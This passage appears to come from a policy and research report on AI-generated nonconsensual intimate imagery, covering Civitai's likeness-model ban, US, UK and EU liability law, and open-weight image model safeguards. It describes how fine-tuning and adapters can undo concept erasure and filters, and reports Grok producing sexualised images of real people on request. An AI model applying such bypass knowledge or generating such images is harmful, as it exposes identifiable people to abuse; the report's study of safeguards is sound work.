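Suppose the tenth of models that survived the ban had accounted for 40% of downloads before it. If people download each of those models a quarter as often, because they are harder to find, total downloads fall to 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% of their former level. If people download them as often as before, the total falls only to 40%. No one has published the figures needed to choose between these cases.

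There are good reasons to expect some reduction. On Civitai, visitors could find a likeness model by name, see example pictures and run it on the site's own generator. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find the re-uploaded copy. The archivists built a separate website with descriptions, pictures and links, which restored part of what Civitai had offered, but people had to know about it. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of NCII, "at least temporarily".

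The ban also stopped new uploads, so an archive of old files won't include a model of someone who first attracts attention a year later. Someone would have to train a new model of that person and find another way to share it. The ban probably does less for people whose models were already in circulation, because users had downloaded such models millions of times, by Hawkins and colleagues' count, and nobody can recall those copies.

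People may also switch tools. *It Takes a Forum* recorded only a brief rise in tool-sharing posts after the ban, which suggests that those forums didn't permanently replace Civitai. But image editors and dedicated undressing services don't require a likeness model. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported that undressing services were "as entrenched as ever" two years after the first school cases of 2023, even though a major site for sharing deepfakes had closed. A ban on likeness models could therefore work as intended without much reducing the total number of abusive images.

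Hubs could cooperate to make it harder for banned models to move from one hub to another. Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the hashes of the models Civitai deleted, and Hugging Face could have used them to find every unaltered copy automatically. Thorn's shared list already lets hubs do this for models optimised to produce AI CSAM. A list of likeness models would need more care, because some have legitimate uses. For instance, two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might use one for satire.

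### Payment companies as regulators

Journalists had been reporting on abuse at Civitai since 2023, and the site had responded with limited controls. Payment companies got it to make changes and, within about two months of the first ones, to remove every likeness model. They had this power because most users paid by card for the currency Civitai sold. They could also act without waiting for a new law or examining each file. A business is surely entitled to refuse to profit from NCII.

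But the payment companies' priorities were odd. The April 2025 rules banned several kinds of fictional sexual content while Civitai continued to host models of real people who hadn't consented. Those rules make sense if a payment company mainly wants to avoid being associated with embarrassing material, but they are hard to justify as a way to prevent harm to victims. Tensor.Art's restrictions went further and covered lawful pornography of invented adults, even though its creators had harmed nobody.

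404 Media describes payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. Civitai did not name the processor that demanded the changes, so users had no published rules to read and no obvious way to appeal. Civitai also could not be sure what would satisfy the processor, which cut the site off even after it had changed its policies.

Pressure from payment companies also has limited reach. It had no visible effect on Hugging Face, whose income doesn't depend on hobbyists buying credits for pictures. If Civitai's adult site now accepts only cryptocurrency, as Sogni reports, card companies have lost most of their influence over the part of the business that worried them.

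A narrower approach would keep much of the benefit. A payment company could publish a rule that hubs must remove likeness models unless the person shown has consented, with an exception for non-sexual satire of public figures. It could give hubs a deadline, let creators appeal, and leave lawful adult material alone. Civitai's experience suggests a hub dependent on card payments would comply quickly. Hubs that don't rely on such payments would need another reason to act.

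## Who is legally responsible for a model that can produce abuse

Card companies can stop serving a hub without proving that anyone broke the law, but prosecutors and regulators have to show who did what. A single abusive image may involve five separate acts: making the image, sharing it, making the model, hosting the model, and running it for users.

Suppose a German company releases a general image model with open weights. A fan trains an adapter on photographs of a television gardener and uploads it to an American company's hub with harmless example pictures. The hub lets visitors run the model and the adapter on its own generator. A stranger uses them to make a realistic intimate picture of the gardener, who agreed to none of this, and posts it on a social network. The stranger is the easiest to hold responsible. The developer, the fan and the hub each supplied something with lawful uses,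 and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union treat them differently.

### The United States

The main U.S. federal law is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including "digital forgeries", in certain circumstances. A digital forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person. If it shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that publication caused it, and the offence excludes matters of public concern. The offence doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

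The Act also requires certain platforms to set up a process for reporting these images and to remove them within 48 hours of a report. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, which began on 19 May 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove copies, the law firm ZwillGen explains. If a platform follows the process, people can't successfully sue it for removing an image that turns out to be lawful.

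The Act, as quoted by Nelson Mullins (2025), another law firm, applies the duty to a site or app that "serves the public" and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". Civitai seems to fit, since its users supply both the models and the pictures. But the duty concerns "visual depictions", and an adapter isn't one in any ordinary sense. If the gardener found the stranger's picture in the hub's gallery, the hub would have to remove the picture within 48 hours but could leave the adapter online.

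Federal law defines a visual depiction to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". This phrase fits an ordinary picture file much better than an adapter, whose output also depends on the checkpoint and the prompt, but a lawyer might argue that it covers both. That argument would be stronger for a model that had memorised one particular intimate photograph.

The gardener might sue the hub instead. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from civil claims over material that users supply, so the hub could rely on it for hosting the adapter. The hub's position is weaker for the generator, because the hub's own computers produced the picture. How far Section 230 covers generated images is disputed.

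### The United Kingdom's offences for tools

British law covers more of the five acts. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create a realistic fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, according to Richard Nelson LLP's *Sharing images without consent*. In England, the stranger would have committed an offence before posting anything.

Section 99 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover an adapter as well as an undressing website. The maximum sentence is three years. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the thing was for this use, but they don't have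 to prove what the maker intended.

The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the model's use without the consent of the person shown. Because consent is relevant only to this defence, the offence could apply to an adult performer who sells a sexual model of their own likeness. The performer would have to show they had tried to stop buyers from using it on other people.

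A service that stores users' files, such as a hub, commits no offence if it didn't know that a file was a generator and promptly removes it on finding out. A hub therefore doesn't have to test every upload, but it can't safely ignore a detailed report. This protection covers only storage, so a hub that also supplies a service by running the adapter for visitors would probably have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence.

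Section 72 of the same Act creates a separate offence for tools that make child sexual abuse images, but it had not come into force by August 2026. It will apply to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a thing "for use for creating" such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unlike the nudification offence, it will cover possession, so someone who keeps such an adapter could be convicted without generating any images. People who possess or supply a child abuse image generator will have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.

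In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the legal definition of a child abuse image includes some drawings and other non-photographic images, while in Scotland it includes only photographs and images that look like photographs.

Section 77, also not in force by August, makes it an offence to run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. The offence carries up to ten years in prison. A forum administrator who helped members trade abusive adapters could be guilty, but a hub that was only careless would not be.

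A charity or developer that tests a suspect model may have to possess it, so testing needs special treatment. The UK government's factsheet on child abuse material, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a power for ministers to let relevant organisations hold these generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. The intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have their own defences. Anyone else would have to prove, after being charged, that they were preventing or investigating crime, so permission in advance is much safer for a laboratory.

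### The Online Safety Act and Civitai's withdrawal

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services that carry users' content, including services based abroad. It defines content to include "data of any description", so a model file can count. Whether the file is illegal content depends on the criminal law, which is one reason the new offences for tools matter to hubs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is higher, and can seek court orders to block a site.

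Civitai blocked British visitors at 11:59 p.m. UTC on 24 July 2025, just before new UK duties to protect children from pornography and other harmful material took effect on 25 July. In its notice, copied on the Privacy Guides forum in *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, Civitai cited biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. It said a team of its size couldn't feasibly comply. Some forum users suspected that the real reason was abusive content. Civitai had removed its likeness models two months earlier, so it can't have left to keep them, but it still hosted a lot of adult material that would have required age checks.

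The withdrawal probably did little to protect victims in Britain. People elsewhere could still use the site to make abusive pictures of someone in Leeds, and people in Britain kept the files they had already downloaded. Many hobbyists may also have lost a source of models for making pictures of dragons and landscapes.

Ofcom (2025) announced in October 2025 that sites that restrict British access stay on a watchlist. In July 2026, however, Ofcom (2026) concluded in a case about an overseas suicide forum that a block on British visitors was the most it could achieve under the Act. The same reasoning would apply to a foreign hub. Ofcom added that it was discussing stronger powers with the government.

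Most of Ofcom's recent work concerns images. In September 2026, it warned companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high-risk, and that several began using StopNCII, which recognises known intimate images by their hashes, while others blocked British users. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules on child abuse material. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act also requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, along with copies. Hash matching and removal don't stop an adapter from making new images.

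### The European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*. Violators face the Act's highest tier of penalties, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

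A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and releases it under their own name, breaks the rules in either of two situations:

- Producing the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The regulation's recitals, or introductory notes, list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, training a model to refuse, output filters and ways to report abuse. Adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also correct reported misuse, but the recitals take into account how they released the system and specifically mention open-source releases. A developer who can't recall downloaded copies presumably wouldn't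 have to.

The AI Act's bans on use apply only to "deployers" who use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a private individual working at home is probably not covered. Prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law, which the Act leaves them free to use.

The bans may not cover adapters. They apply to AI systems, and the fan could argue that an adapter is only a part of one. A regulator might answer that an adapter published with a named checkpoint and instructions is a system in practice. It's also unclear how the bans apply to a checkpoint released in 2022, or to an adapter that someone copies from one hub to another, because "placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time. The bans are too new for courts to have settled either question.

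The Digital Services Act is the main law for hosts. A host isn't liable for illegal material that users store with it if it doesn't know about the material, or if it acts quickly once it does. It must give people a way to report such material, but it has no general duty to search for it. A precise report about the gardener's adapter should therefore oblige the hub to act only if supplying the adapter breaks EU or national law.

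Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create. Civitai's worldwide audience in late 2024 was well below that threshold. The 2026 regulation gives the European Commission power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, but that power does not cover mid-sized hubs.

### What "designed to" leaves out

People often want to ban tools "designed to" produce abuse. The phrase could refer to what the maker wanted, how the maker advertised the tool, or what the tool does well. These can differ, and the laws use different tests. The British child abuse offence depends on whether someone made or adapted the tool for that use. The nudification offence depends on what a reasonable person would think. The EU test is the purpose stated in a provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, with foreseeability as an alternative.

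The table shows how a narrow test of the maker's aim and the two laws on intimate images of adults would apply to four kinds of model. The entries are interpretations because courts have not yet decided such cases.

| Model | Narrow "designed to" test | UK nudification offence | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with strong safeguards | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
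| General image editor that undresses people on a plain request | Not covered | Disputed | Probably covered |
| Likeness adapter with modest examples | Not covered | Depends on the circumstances | Disputed |
| Adapter advertised for nude pictures of a named person | Covered | Covered | Covered if it counts as an AI system |

The narrow test, which considers only a model's purpose, works poorly for image editors. Most of the editors that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested would undress a woman in an image on request. The test would excuse every developer, since they presumably built the editors for ordinary editing. The EU's test would not excuse them, because the result was easy to foresee and users could get it without modifying the editor.

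Likeness adapters are harder to judge. The fan's page shows a gardener and some tomatoes, and the fan may have intended nothing more. A reasonable person could also consider the tags, the uploader's other files and any comments the uploader had answered. If the same account had published 40 adapters of actresses tagged for sex appeal, the modest pictures would count for less. But uploaders can learn not to leave such clues, as they did when they gave likeness models generic titles on Hugging Face.

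Responsibility is harder to assign when someone combines an adapter for a person's likeness with one that depicts nudity in general. Perhaps neither maker intended an intimate picture of that person. The British offences cover things that "facilitate" the creation of prohibited images, so they can cover components, but prosecutors must still show that the component was for that use.

A purpose test benefits developers of general models most. The UK government says in its factsheet that the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is meant for offenders who optimise models. The offence contains no exemption for developers. They are protected by the words "for use", which shouldn't cover a company that releases a model for general illustration, even if it knows some people will misuse the model.

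### Responsibility for the gardener's picture

| Act | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | Not an offence under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | The stranger commits an offence | Mainly a matter for national criminal law |
| Sharing it | An offence if the harm and other conditions are met | An offence | Mainly a matter for national criminal law |
| Making the model | Not covered by the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Developer probably not liable; the fan's liability depends on the circumstances | Developer needs adequate safeguards; the fan's position is disputed |
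| Hosting it | The removal duty probably doesn't cover the adapter | If the adapter is a prohibited generator, the hub must remove it once it knows | If the adapter is illegal, the hub must act once it knows |
| Running it for users | Civil liability is disputed | The hub may need to prove that it took all reasonable steps | The hub may count as a provider or deployer |

The fan's and the hub's legal positions are the least certain. In Britain and the EU, a hub's duty to remove the adapter depends on whether the adapter is unlawful, which depends on how a court interprets the fan's page. The gardener can object to the adapter's existence, but none of these laws bans an adult likeness model simply because the person shown didn't consent to it. Civitai's own rule, in place since May 2025, is stricter.

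The case for holding a hub responsible is stronger when it runs a model than when it only hosts one, because the hub can then refuse a request and can't claim that the abuse happened on a computer it doesn't control.

### Free expression and rushed rules

A ban on tools can restrict lawful art along with abuse. The European Union responds to this objection in the recitals, which explain that its ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures of identifiable people and excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and pictures made with consent. A cartoonist could still draw a head of state naked, and an artist could still generate nudes of people who don't exist. These limits answer most of the objection. The British child abuse offence is more open to the same criticism because it extends to some drawings, though those drawings were already illegal to possess.

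Under the American removal duty, a platform risks FTC action if it keeps a reported image but has legal protection if it removes a lawful one. With 48 hours to decide, a cautious company will remove almost anything reported, perhaps including satire or journalism. Victims can reply that an intimate image may spread widely in two days. That justifies quick removal, but not refusing to restore a picture after a proper appeal.

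EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the EU rushed its bans and that legislators should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include the bans, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council and Parliament each proposed a version, and the final text set out the conditions in more detail than either. The process may have been hurried, but the result is more careful than a simple ban on nudification would have been. Still, the unresolved status of adapters suggests that EDRi's criticism has some merit.

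### Research access

Researchers worry that the same laws will punish people who look for abusive models. The EU's ban on child abuse material allows testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) where national law provides a defence. The EU's ban on adult intimate material has no equivalent exception, but researchers can often avoid the problem by testing with pictures of invented people, as AI Forensics did, because no identifiable person is involved.

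British researchers have less certainty. The specific defences to the nudification offence cover crime prevention, the security services and Ofcom, and none is specifically for universities. A researcher who only downloads an existing tool isn't making or supplying one, so they shouldn't be committing the offence. Someone who builds a working tool for an experiment or sends it to a colleague would have to argue that it wasn't for nudification, or that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. Ministers could reduce the risk by creating an authorisation scheme like the one for child abuse image generators.

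### Liability for open-source developers

Developers of open models object that they can't control what strangers do with a download. Small teams also can't afford the lawyers and testing that a large company can, and some may stop publishing. The UK replies that its offences aimed at tools made for abuse don't cover developers of general-purpose models. The EU replies that it requires only reasonable safeguards, suited to the system and how its developer released it.

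Responsibility then depends largely on what the EU means by "significant technical modification". Switching off a filter through a setting surely isn't one. A developer who relies entirely on a removable filter is therefore at legal risk, because it is easy to foresee what the model can do with the filter off.

It is harder to say whether adding an adapter significantly modifies a model. A user can add one in a few clicks, but someone had to choose pictures and train it, and it may let the model do something it couldn't do before. If regulators call that change insignificant, they will in effect require developers to make open models resist fine-tuning, which most current methods can't reliably do. It makes more sense to treat training an adapter as a significant modification and hold its maker responsible for what it adds, along with any hub that knowingly supplies or runs it. The developer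 would remain responsible for what the model can do without the adapter.

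## What the evidence implies for releasing open image models

Even if the law holds an adapter's maker responsible for what the adapter adds, the developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights. The argument for restraint has five premises:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it.
2. Retraining can undo some of the developer's safeguards.
3. Tags and hubs make this easier for many people.
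4. Some of those people commit serious abuse.
5. Developers can foresee the abuse and reduce it at a reasonable cost.

Someone who accepts all five premises should want developers to build more protection into a model before publishing it, and sometimes to withhold it. But some of the premises are better supported than others.

### Retraining and recall

People can retrain open weights, and a developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Outside testing found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI then restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

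Casper and his co-authors think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make doing so laborious. But the fine-tuning required may be more than most people will bother with. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) give some idea of how much it takes in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used four existing methods to erase either Van Gogh's style or golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained each altered model on pictures of other things, starting with those most similar to the erased concept, and checked whether that concept returned.

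In one of the eight cases, the erasure had failed from the start. In three others the concept came back, once after only 50 training pictures, and in the remaining four it did not. A hobbyist who trains a model on something harmless can therefore undo a safeguard by accident, though some erasure methods hold up much better than others. The experiment doesn't show how well those methods would hold up if a determined user trained the model directly on golf balls.

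### Access and abuse

The evidence that hubs make misuse easier is stronger than the evidence that tags do. Hubs let people who have never trained a model download a finished one with instructions, and celebrity models alone were downloaded millions of times. Tags clearly give precise control, but no one has measured how much abuse depends on them. Skilled people need neither hubs nor tags, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that many perpetrators of this abuse are minors with little technical skill, who are the most likely to give up when a task becomes harder.

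Some image editors undress people on a plain request, which complicates the premise that abuse depends on community tags and adapters. The argument for restraint in releasing these editors is simpler, because the developer's own model is enough for the abuse.

The role of open models in serious abuse is well established for some kinds of images and uncertain for others. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making AI CSAM. Nobody knows how many sexual images of adults people have made with likeness models, and most uses of open models are probably lawful. But the argument requires only that some serious abuse depends on open models, as it did when offenders trained adapters on images of known victims.

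Developers almost certainly foresaw such harm after November 2022, when Stability AI's chief executive pointed out that users could retrain version 2 of Stable Diffusion. Legislators have started to treat it as foreseeable too, and since 2025 Arkansas has let its attorney general sue image-model developers who lack reasonable safeguards. It is much harder to establish how much a developer's choices reduce abuse.

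### A study of ten video models

Kamachee and his co-authors tried to answer that question for video. On 8 October 2025 they looked on Hugging Face for general-purpose video models released since 2024 with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped them into ten families. They then searched more than 50 websites and online groups for places where they could count sexual and other results separately, and chose six Reddit forums, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai material.

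For each family of models, they compared two market shares:

R = (share of sexual results) / (share of other results)

If R is above 1, the family is more prominent in sexual results than in ordinary ones. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40.08% of the sexual results on Reddit and 15.79% of the ordinary ones, so its R was 2.54. The researchers also read each developer's technical report and licence for safeguards, and wrote to all ten developers, one of which replied briefly. The table gives the researchers' figures for six of the families.

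| Model family | R, Reddit | R, models on Civitai and the archive | R, videos on Civitai | Safeguards reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence on data filtering |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | Not available | Licence bans NCII |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | Licence bans NCII |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | Not available | Tests for sexual content; licence bans NCII |
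| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not available | None |

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use the first four disproportionately for sexual content. They also conclude that developers who publish capable video models without effective filtering or later safety training foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced. None of the ten reported safety-training the finished model or releasing it in stages.

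The study gives good evidence that developers say little about safeguards, but weaker evidence that safeguards explain the pattern of use. Wan had the highest ratio on Reddit even though its developer reported filtering its data. Mochi's ratios were among the lowest, though its developer reported no safeguards. Developers may do more or less than they report, and Wan's filter may have been poor. People may also choose Wan because it makes better videos or suits their computers. Much of its prominence reflects its general popularity, since it also accounted for 91% of the non-sexual videos counted on Civitai.

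The measurements are also rough. Search results include posts that merely mention a model, and sexual content is only a stand-in for NCII, since much of it may be lawful. LTX-Video looks disproportionately sexual on one of three measures. The paper gives two different Reddit ratios for Wan, 2.54 and 1.39, though both are above 1. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't directly analyse how safeguards affect harm because developers report so little.

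The paper's stronger evidence is that sexual models fell by a factor of about 199 from Stable Diffusion 1 to Stable Diffusion 2, after Stability AI filtered the data for version 2. The paper also gives the ratio of sexual to other altered models, which was 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. With the counts of sexual models, these ratios imply about 75,700 non-sexual models built on version 1 and only 930 on version 2. Non-sexual models therefore fell by a factor of about 81, and sexual models fell by a factor of only about 2.5 relative to them.

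Most of the drop therefore happened because people stopped using version 2 for any purpose. Filtering may have caused some of that, since one Reddit user said people left it because it couldn't generate sexual content. On this evidence, filtering can greatly reduce sexual use of a model, but partly by making the model unpopular. A developer can't rely on that when users can switch to another good model.

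### What one more release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible:

marginal risk = H(existing tools and the new model) − H(existing tools)

Older open models stay in circulation whatever developers do now, so a new model that is no better at anything adds little expected harm. Developers sometimes go further and argue that, with so many models available, holding back or safeguarding one more makes no difference. Kamachee and his co-authors call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it, drawing a comparison with online piracy. One review of studies found that removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. People could still find free copies, but many no longer took the trouble.

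The comparison works well for hubs, which resemble search engines, but less well for a developer's decision to publish, because withholding a new model doesn't make the old ones harder to find. That decision should depend on whether the new model is more useful for abuse than the old ones.

New releases sometimes plainly add to the harm. Flux made images more realistic, and uploads of models fine-tuned to depict celebrities jumped when it appeared. Image-editing models then reduced the effort needed, and video models made possible a form of abuse that the Internet Watch Foundation had barely recorded before 2025. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of any single release, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the harm was already as great as it could be in 2022.

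A developer should therefore ask whether a model adds realism, ease of use, video or editing to what people can already run at home. The comparison should include only tools that can produce abusive material, so a closed service that refuses such requests doesn't count, even if its pictures are better.

Even if each developer accurately compares its new model with those already available, these separate comparisons can miss the combined effect of several releases. If five successive releases each increase the number of people able to make a convincing fake by 10%, each developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but together the releases increase the number by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Developers and regulators should therefore also compare a new model with what was available a few years earlier.

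### What Grok shows about closed models

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent abuse by itself. Qiwei and colleagues recount that in late December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture made with Grok that showed an undressed woman on a SpaceX rocket. Users asked Grok for about 311,000 images in the week before he shared it and 4.4 million in the week after. By one estimate, most of the later requests were for sexualised images. Grok was a closed system, so xAI could have screened each request before an image was made.

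Misuse of a closed service can also rise with little warning. In November 2025, Kamachee and colleagues measured Grok's video generator on Reddit with the method they used for the open models. It accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results but had an R of only 0.58, well below Wan's. The following month, Grok's image editor became a leading example of AI abuse. Other closed services have had failures too. Ding and colleagues cite a report that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis.

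A careful open release may do less harm than a careless closed service, but closing a model still has benefits. DALL-E 2 was closed, like Grok, but OpenAI used the controls that a closed service makes possible, and no comparable abuse is known. xAI could also tighten Grok's controls for every user at once, which it couldn't have done with downloaded copies.

Grok also affects the marginal risk of releasing an open model. While a popular service freely makes sexualised pictures of real people, an open model with the same ability adds less risk than it otherwise would. Once the service is fixed, the open model adds more risk, but it is too late to withdraw the model.

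### What open weights are good for

A company may change its closed image model while an illustrator is halfway through a picture book. With a downloaded model, the illustrator can finish the book in the same style and train an adapter on earlier drawings. A small studio can build a product on open weights without paying a competitor for every image. An architect can edit confidential plans without sending them to another company. The same privacy hides abuse, and a developer can't remove it for abusers while keeping it for the architect.

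Researchers need open weights to study safeguards. The Sprigatito and golf ball experiments both required retraining a model, which scientists could do with Stable Diffusion without asking permission. Casper and colleagues and Kamachee's team criticize how developers release these models, but both groups list open research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of open models. Kamachee's team adds that consenting adults may want sexual images, and that some countries are likely to protect this as free expression.

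No study has measured these benefits on a scale that allows direct comparison with the harms, but we can more easily ask which benefits a particular safeguard would remove. Withholding the weights removes nearly all of them. Removing explicit pictures from the training data hardly affects the architect and affects the illustrator only a little, provided the filter doesn't also remove ordinary pictures of people. It mainly affects people who want lawful sexual images. The strongest argument for restraint therefore supports making open models safer, and it supports keeping weights private only when a developer can't make a model reasonably safe.

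### What a developer can do

| Option | Main cost | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Computing, and loss of harmless pictures | Users adding the content later |
| Leaving out abilities or withholding weights | A less useful model, or the loss of openness | Use of other models |
| Staged release | Delay, and running a service | Misuse that begins after full release |
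| Resistance to fine-tuning | May hinder legitimate changes | Enough determined retraining |
| Tests that include fine-tuning | Expert time and legal care | Anything the testers didn't try |
| Licence terms | Restrictions on lawful users | Private use that ignores the terms |
| Agreements with hubs | Monitoring and negotiation | Movement to other hosts |

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* compared more than 20 ways to detect pictures of children in a training set so they can be filtered out. The best caught 93.9% of the pictures that showed children but flagged 35% of those that didn't. In a collection of two billion pictures, 7% of them showing children, a detector with those error rates would miss about 8.5 million and wrongly remove about 650 million. A developer could wrongly remove fewer pictures by accepting more misses.

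Casper and colleagues describe a method for filtering language models' training data that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. They report that removing whole fields of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing simple tendencies, such as toxic language. It isn't clear which of these sexual imagery resembles, but a visual concept that a model can learn from a few pictures is probably closer to a simple tendency. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the more encouraging results for text will carry over to images.

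**Leaving out abilities.** A developer can filter the training data more broadly. OpenAI once trained an image model on data without any people, and its researchers couldn't get the model to draw any. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* points out that such a model would be far less general than any existing commercial or open one. It could suit landscapes or furniture, but few people would choose it to illustrate a novel. A less drastic option is to publish a text-to-image model but keep the photograph editor on the company's own servers. Users could still train likeness adapters, but they would lose the easiest way to alter a photograph of a classmate.

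Some methods suppress a concept while the model is running, without changing its weights. *eval-unlearn* (2026) counts these as "unlearning", researchers' term for removing a concept from a trained model. These methods can work well on a company's servers, but someone who runs the model at home can leave them out.

**Staged release.** A company can offer a model through its own service first, watch how people misuse it, and fix the model before publishing the weights. It can also let selected customers fine-tune the model on the company's machines. This is the only option that lets a developer see real misuse while it still controls the model. Staged release takes time and money, and Kamachee's team notes that this is harder on academics and small companies. People who plan to misuse the model may also wait for the download, so a trial with little misuse doesn't prove that the model is safe.

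**Resistance to fine-tuning.** This field has made the most progress recently. Aladawi and colleagues train an already altered model a little further in a way meant to keep the erased concept from returning. In simplified form, they change each update g to the model's weights as follows:

g′ = g − gP

The matrix P picks out the directions in which the model represents similar-looking things. If g is (3, 4) and P covers only the first direction, removing that direction leaves g′ as (0, 4). This is meant to make later training on similar subjects less likely to disturb the erasure. For golf balls, building P from ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs worked better than building it from tennis balls and basketballs, because the first group looks more like golf balls.

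The extra training takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. In the most vulnerable case, it narrowly kept Van Gogh's style from returning. A classifier recognised the style in at most 28.6% of pictures, and the researchers counted 30% as a return. Golf balls still came back, but at the fifth of ten checkpoints instead of the second. One of the eight original erasures had failed, and the method couldn't repair it. The researchers tested only an old model and two harmless concepts.

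Kamachee's team cites a 2025 method that withstood prolonged, deliberate training on sexual images while still letting the model learn harmless ones. This test is more relevant, but it doesn't show that the protection would last against someone with more time. Another method is designed to damage related harmless abilities when someone tries to restore the erased concept, which could also spoil a legitimate user's work.

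In its *Annual Integrity Transparency Report*, which covers April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says it tested all its generative models for the ability to produce child abuse material and found no problems. The tests used prompts for adult nudity and sexual activity as a legal substitute. A British police unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and couldn't get it to produce such material. These are useful checks on the models as released, but the summary doesn't mention any tests after fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about the versions people might share on a hub.

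Even without fine-tuning, a model can pass a test and still draw the concept its developer tried to remove. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that this can happen when testers start from only one random noise pattern, because the model may still draw the concept from others. Suppose a developer has tried to remove umbrellas, but the model still draws one from 2% of starting patterns. A test with one pattern would miss this 98% of the time. With 100 patterns the chance of missing it falls to about 13%, and with 200 to about 2%. Developers should test with varied noise patterns, then fine-tune the model and repeat the test. Where testing the real concept would be illegal, they can use a harmless substitute, though the model may respond differently to it.

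The transparency report also shows how little a developer can see of how its model is used after release. Stability AI sent 13 reports to the US centre that collects them for child abuse material, and it says these reports cover what it detects through its own service. It labels pictures from that service as AI-made but had not built such labels into its openly released models. The low number of reports therefore doesn't show that people rarely misuse downloaded copies.

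### Stability AI changes its terms

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 July 2025, prohibits NCII, illegal pornography and any content "relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". It applies both to people who run the weights on their own computers and to those who use the models through another company's website. As a penalty, Stability AI may suspend or end a violator's access to its products and services. Losing access matters to a business that depends on the company, but it hardly affects someone who already has the weights and runs them offline.

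Civitai complied the day before the deadline. It removed the affected Stability AI models from its generator, along with 563 adapters, merged models and other derivatives. It also banned new images rated R or above made with them and deleted the existing ones, which numbered fewer than 6,000. The 563 derivatives remained available for download, and Civitai said people had used them very little.

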